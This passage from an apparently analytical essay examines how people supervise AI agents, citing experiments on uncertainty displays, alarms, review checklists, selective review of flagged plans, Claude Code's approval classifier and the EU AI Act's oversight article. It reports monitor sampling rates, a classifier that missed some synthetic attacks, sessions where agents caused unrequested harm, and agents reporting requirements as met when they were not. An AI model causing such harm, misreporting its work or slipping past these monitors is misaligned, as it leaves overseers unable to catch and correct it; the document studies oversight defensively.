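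Errors are also rarer in most real work than in these experiments. Half the answers in both medical studies were wrong, so almost any extra caution helped. With general hedges, Kim and colleagues' participants spent 2.23 minutes on a hedged answer and 1.84 on an unhedged one. A supervisor who took that much longer over each of 50 hedged steps would spend about 20 extra minutes, nearly all of it on sound steps if only one was flawed.

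Timing also matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's answer has no effect until someone uses it, but an agent may buy the flights while the traveller is still reading how uncertain it is. The agent has to warn her about the date before step 3 and wait for her reply.

Checking an agent's work can also be harder than looking up an answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their detection rate varied widely between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. A low confidence score from the agent might have led them to run more tests, but if those tests could not reveal the defect, passing results would only have reassured them further.

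### Five conditions for a display to work

These results suggest that a display improves supervision only if all of the following hold:

1. The score separates flawed plans from sound ones.
2. The supervisor notices it.
3. She reads it correctly.
4. She can reach evidence that would reveal the flaw.
5. She has reason to make the effort.

A weakness at any point limits the whole. Suppose a display meets each condition for 80% of the flawed plans that met the one before. It then leads to a catch for 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of flawed plans. Making the score perfect would raise this only to 41%, because the other four conditions would still let plans through. (The supervisor may catch some of the remaining flaws without the display.)

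The table gives the condition that most likely failed in each experiment. Most entries are inferences, because the researchers seldom measured the conditions separately.

| Experiment | What people saw | What probably failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Wording that matched the model's confidence | People had no better source to check | Better estimates, no gain in accuracy |
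| Kim and colleagues | Hedges placed at random | Hedges did not separate right from wrong | Less overreliance, as a general warning |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | One score for the answer | The score separated answers poorly, or checks failed | No reliable gain |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | A score for each step | People saw less reason to check elsewhere | Less outside checking, no gain |
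| Villavicencio and colleagues | Shaded words | People read unshaded words as confirmed | More agreement, no gain |
| Chen, Luo and Sra | Confidence after an initial answer | Unclear | Higher accuracy, effect on overreliance uncertain |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Well-calibrated scores | Nothing apparent | Higher accuracy |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Scores of 65% to 80% on a ship's aid | Scores were too similar, with nothing else to check | No reliable gain |
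| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons and uncertainty for vehicle plans | Nothing apparent | More flawed plans rejected |

On the medical questions, access to outside evidence was not always enough. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study reported carefully verifying every answer and being very confident in the result, but got only half the questions right.

A check also has to be independent of the planner. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in the responses of a chatbot that 77 people used for three tasks, including planning a trip. Some of the people who overrelied most hesitated over a response and asked the chatbot about it, but still accepted the false information. If the traveller asks the program whether it is sure about 12 May, the program may repeat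 last year's date.

Supervisors may have more reason to check an AI's output than participants in online experiments, who have little to lose. Prompting supervisors to check need not make a system unpleasant to use. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) reports positive effects on user experience from an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, both on how people verify an agent's output.

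Researchers who test a display on agents could measure each condition, not just the final decision. For example, they could ask supervisors which warnings they saw and what they thought the warnings meant. If a display failed, researchers could then tell whether to improve the estimates, change the wording or provide a better source.

For the Lisbon trip, a promising design would have the program pause before buying the flights and display the message, "The invitation gives no date. 12 May is a guess based on last year's workshop," beside a link to the organisers' page. The traveller would probably notice and understand the message, and she could check the date in a minute before risking a €400 fare. But the program would first have to identify the date as a guess. If it treated last year's date as a fact, she would see no message and have no added reason to open the page.

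## Choosing what a person reviews and adding other safeguards

A traveller planning one trip would probably read a message saying that 12 May is a guess, but someone supervising a thousand trips might never see it. Her employer could instead use the planner's uncertainty scores to choose which plans she reviews. The most uncertain plans would go to her and the rest would run without her review, so she would not have to notice a score on a busy screen.

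### Reading fewer plans more carefully

Suppose a travel company's planner produces 1,000 plans a day, 50 of them flawed, and one supervisor has a little over eight hours to review them. She can skim every plan for 30 seconds, or spend five minutes on each of 100 plans and let the other 900 run unreviewed.

For illustration, we can assume that skimming catches 13.6% of flaws, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command, and that careful review catches 80%. The first rate comes from reviewing commands, not plans, and the second is a guess.

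| What she does | Flawed plans she reads | Flawed plans she catches | Flawed plans that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims all 1,000 plans | 50 | about 7 | about 43 |
| Reviews 100 flagged plans that hold 40% of the flaws | 20 | 16 | 34 |
| Reviews 100 flagged plans that hold 10% of the flaws | 5 | 4 | 46 |

Careful review catches more flaws than skimming only if the flagged plans contain at least 17% of the flaws (13.6/80). Choosing 100 plans at random would include about 10%. If the reviewer caught only half the flaws in the plans she read carefully, the flagged plans would have to contain at least 27%. She could really miss that many, since almost half of the medical students who opened a drug reference in Lyell and colleagues' experiment still followed the false alert it contradicted.

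If the scores of flawed and sound plans follow normal curves of equal width, a modest AUROC of about 0.60 is enough for the flagged plans to hold 17% of the flaws, while holding 40% takes about 0.79. With AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64, like those of Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents, selection might do no better than skimming. With an AUROC of 0.73, the best that Li and colleagues got from token probabilities, the flagged plans would hold about 31% of the flaws and the supervisor would catch about 13. Overconfidence alone doesn't affect the selection, which depends only on how the scores rank the plans.

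The supervisor would also see flawed plans more often, which would give her more reason to stay alert. When the flagged plans contain 40% of the flaws, one in five of the plans she reviews is flawed, instead of one in twenty.

Even then, 34 flawed plans run. The company can reduce the damage by choosing which plans she reviews based on expected loss, the chance of a flaw multiplied by its cost. A plan with a 5% chance of losing €2,000 is more worth reviewing than one with a 30% chance of losing €50.

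AI companies already select what people read, although they look for harmful behaviour, not uncertainty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) draws on the companies' own reports. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50. The paper estimates that people review about one record in a million, or fewer. At OpenAI, monitors escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of internal coding work.

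Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and wrote their report to warn policymakers. The tiny fractions are not alarming in themselves, since most of the work is presumably harmless. The important number is how many of the harmful records end up among the 50, which can't be worked out from the fractions.

The travel company would have a similar problem. If nobody reads the 900 unflagged plans, nobody knows how many flaws they contain until customers complain. Each day, the supervisor could replace ten of her flagged plans with ten unflagged ones chosen at random. If 30 of the 900 were flawed, she would find one about every three days. Over a few months, this would show whether the scores were missing more flaws than the company thought.

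Choosing which plans a person reviews might also affect her skill. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that automation can leave people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice they need to handle them. Reviewing a random sample of plans would also help a little, by reminding her what an ordinary plan looks like.

### False alarms and missed flaws

In the favourable case, 80 of the 100 flagged plans are sound. A supervisor who finds nothing wrong with most of the flagged plans may begin to skim them as well. She would then catch about three flaws a day, fewer than if she skimmed every plan.

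Research on alarms gives some idea of how likely this is. It distinguishes compliance, which means acting on a warning, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when there is no warning. False alarms should reduce compliance, while missed problems should reduce reliance.

The distinction goes back to Meyer's (2001) *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students in a simulated production task had a warning light whose accuracy varied between groups. They partly adjusted to its accuracy but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. They found these warnings hardest to ignore when they were built into the information being judged. A worthless uncertainty score might therefore do more harm when built into a plan than when shown beside it. Meyer developed the distinction further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

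*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments in which 56 people in all, including some licensed pilots, flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while searching for targets and watching for system failures. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms went with poorer handling of the failures. Misses went with poorer performance on the other tasks, probably because people who can't trust the aid to alert them watch the gauges themselves and have less attention for anything else. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

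A more sensitive experiment the same year cast doubt on that. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no aid, and the rest each had one of three aids.

| Aid | Its errors in 80 trials | *d'* for detecting failures | Average response time |
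|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | None | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students who got frequent false alarms detected failures less well than students with no aid. They usually responded to true alarms, but slowly, presumably because they checked the gauge first.

The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so these students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they still tracked the target worse during those periods than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. False alarms had reduced both their reliance and their compliance, whereas misses had no measurable effect on compliance. According to Dixon and colleagues, an earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation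 in Simulated UAV Flights*, similarly found that frequent false alarms drew people's eyes towards the raw data and away from their other tasks.

One proposed explanation is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms do more to make the whole system seem unreliable. The groups were small (eight students or fewer), but the drop in detection was large.

Alarms that miss problems can still be useful. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, alarms that were right between about 69% and 94% of the time all improved monitoring compared with no alarm, though the least reliable one took up more attention and hurt performance on another task.

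The students' results do not justify flagging very few plans at a travel company. The students could check the gauge when the alarm was silent, but the company's unflagged plans run before anyone reads them. A supervisor who stopped trusting that unflagged plans were sound could only ask to review more plans.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A planner can use a graded alarm, which labels warnings about a plan as strong or weak, instead of a single type of flag. A false warning may then do less to reduce trust in the others if it was labeled weak.

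In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarm systems in a study of 44 students. In a simulated chemical plant, an automatic check assessed 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and the students had five seconds per container to decide whether to repair it. They also had to do arithmetic and could not inspect the containers themselves.

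All three systems were equally good at detecting faults, and each gave 68 alerts. The simplest showed a red light for every alert, and 43% of them were right. The second divided its alerts into red ones, which were right 88% of the time, and yellow ones, which were right 29% of the time. The third had red alerts that were right 88% of the time, amber ones that were right 50% of the time and yellow ones that were right 18% of the time. After a practice session, the researchers told the students these figures.

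The first row below comes from the experiment. The other two are calculated from it, assuming that students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour.

| | Red only | Red and yellow | Red, amber and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts acted on, of 68 | 38 | 28 | 29 |
| Faulty containers repaired, of about 29 with alerts | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Sound containers repaired | 22 | 10 | 9 |

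Students acted on every red alert in both graded systems but on only one of the 34 yellow alerts in the third system. They made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two levels of alert than with one, and fewer still with three. Most of the improvement came from avoiding needless repairs, and they did not miss significantly fewer faults. For a supervisor of AI planners, this would mean less underreliance without a clear reduction in overreliance.

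The third level itself may not have helped. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students treated yellow much like green, so a simple alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) also suggest that people may simplify a four-level system by responding the same way to two of its levels.

Letting people check alerts adds to the benefit. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), some participants could compare alerts with the raw data. This improved how they handled alerts with both simple and graded alarms, but it hurt their performance on their other task only with the simple alarm. Combining graded alarms with checking gave the best results, which fits the earlier explanation that warnings help most when people can look into them.

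The travel company could use grades to divide the supervisor's time. She might spend five minutes on each of the 50 most doubtful plans and one minute on a single marked assumption in each of the next 250. She would then cover 300 plans in the time it takes to read 100 in full. But this would work only if the planner marked the right assumption, and agents have so far been poor at identifying which step is likely to fail.

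### Listing requirements and assumptions

How a plan is presented affects how well a supervisor can check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

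In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps and summarises them. On one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

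The second study compared three summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. But each summary came with different tasks, so the difference could be because some errors were easier to spot. Participants also took longest with the checklist.

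Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The traveller made the same mistake when she approved the Lisbon plan because its steps fitted together.

The third study was a better test. Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, four with the old interface and four with a new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. The researchers measured its effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages expressed in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

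| | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The accuracy figures amount to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy therefore rose only because people accepted two more right answers, and overreliance did not change.

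People found errors about 40 seconds faster, which would help a supervisor with 100 plans to read. But with so few judgements, the 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in people's confidence has a lower bound of about zero. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because a person who is sure an answer is right has no reason to keep checking it.

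The green ticks may have contributed to it. The researchers made the checklist by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. In the Lisbon plan, "Arrive before the workshop opens" would have a green tick, because the flight lands before 12 May. The useful line would be further down, among the assumptions.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

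### Judging first and practising with failures

Another approach is to have the supervisor think about the task before she sees the plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on anchoring, people's tendency to agree more with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own.

In a 2021 experiment on AI-assisted decisions, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of preventing overreliance, including asking people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These measures reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

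The experiment concerned single decisions. For a whole plan, the program could ask the supervisor one question first, such as "When does the workshop open?" If she doesn't know, she has a reason to look it up, and if her answer conflicts with the plan, the program can point that out. At a minute per question, 1,000 plans would take more than 16 hours and 100 would take less than two, so this makes more sense after uncertainty scores or expected losses have narrowed the list.

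Training adds no work to the review of each plan. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner and colleagues had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make occasional wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but still not completely.

Experiencing a failure may teach people something that a warning doesn't. Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. But Bahner and colleagues' experiment was small, and the effect might fade after a month of good plans. A company could repeat the lesson by planting errors in the supervisor's real work and telling her afterwards whether she caught them.

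Mitchell and colleagues recommend other organisational measures, such as rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue. These measures are sensible, but they are based on research on attention and automation and were not tested on people who supervise agents.

### Agents that ask and checks that run without a person

An agent can also use its uncertainty to decide when to stop and ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent involve a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what it may spend on its own.

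With a threshold of 80%, an accurate score of 75% for the Lisbon date would stop the program at step 2. If the program overconfidently gave the date 95%, the second condition would still stop it at step 3, because the flights are non-refundable. But it might then ask only whether to buy the flights, and the traveller could approve them without thinking about the date, so the question has to say that the date is a guess.

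The evidence that agents can tell when to ask comes mostly from benchmarks. On Matsnev's household tasks, scoring the request's incompleteness separately raised the agents' average F1 by 73%. F1 penalises both missed and needless questions. But half of those requests were incomplete. If only a few real requests are incomplete, a larger share of the same agent's questions will be needless.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of problems with agents, with one category for agents that ask too little and another for agents that ask too much. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked the agent's questions and wanted more of them, preferably all in one interruption. They had spent only an hour with the agent, so they had little time to tire of its questions.

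Some approvals don't need a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's classifier looks for irreversible, destructive or out-of-bounds actions. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's tester study, requiring people's approval as well would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic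 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Another option is a sandbox, which confines an agent to a closed environment and limits the damage even when every check fails. Anthropic says sandboxes take a lot of work to maintain because users have to configure each new capability. A sandbox is also of little use for an agent that books travel, because the agent has to reach the airline and spend real money.

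The measures would deal with the guess of 12 May in different ways.

| Measure | What it would do about 12 May | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting doubtful plans | Send the plan to a supervisor if the date has a low score | Confidently wrong plans run unread |
| Listing assumptions | Show that the date is a guess, if the agent records it as one | More to read, and possibly false confidence |
| Asking for the date first | Reveal a conflict, or prompt her to look it up | About a minute per plan, and some annoyance |
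| Training with failures | Make her more likely to check | Training time, with an effect that may fade |
| An agent that asks | Stop before the flights, if it recognises the gap | Interruptions, some of them needless |
| A check for dangerous actions | Nothing, since she authorised the purchase | Little of her time |

The last row shows the limit of automated approval. Buying flights for the wrong week is not malicious and is within the program's permissions, so an automated check could catch it only by comparing the date with the organisers' page. A program that can do that might as well do it before proposing the plan. People don't need to review questions that an automated check can settle reliably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that automated monitoring should direct scarce human attention to the cases that need judgement, while a named person keeps the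 final decision. It also notes that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A program that books flights would probably not qualify.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

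Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether overseers can realistically do it at each decision.

The article requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not generally require a person to approve every output. This appears to leave room for selective review. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

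The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
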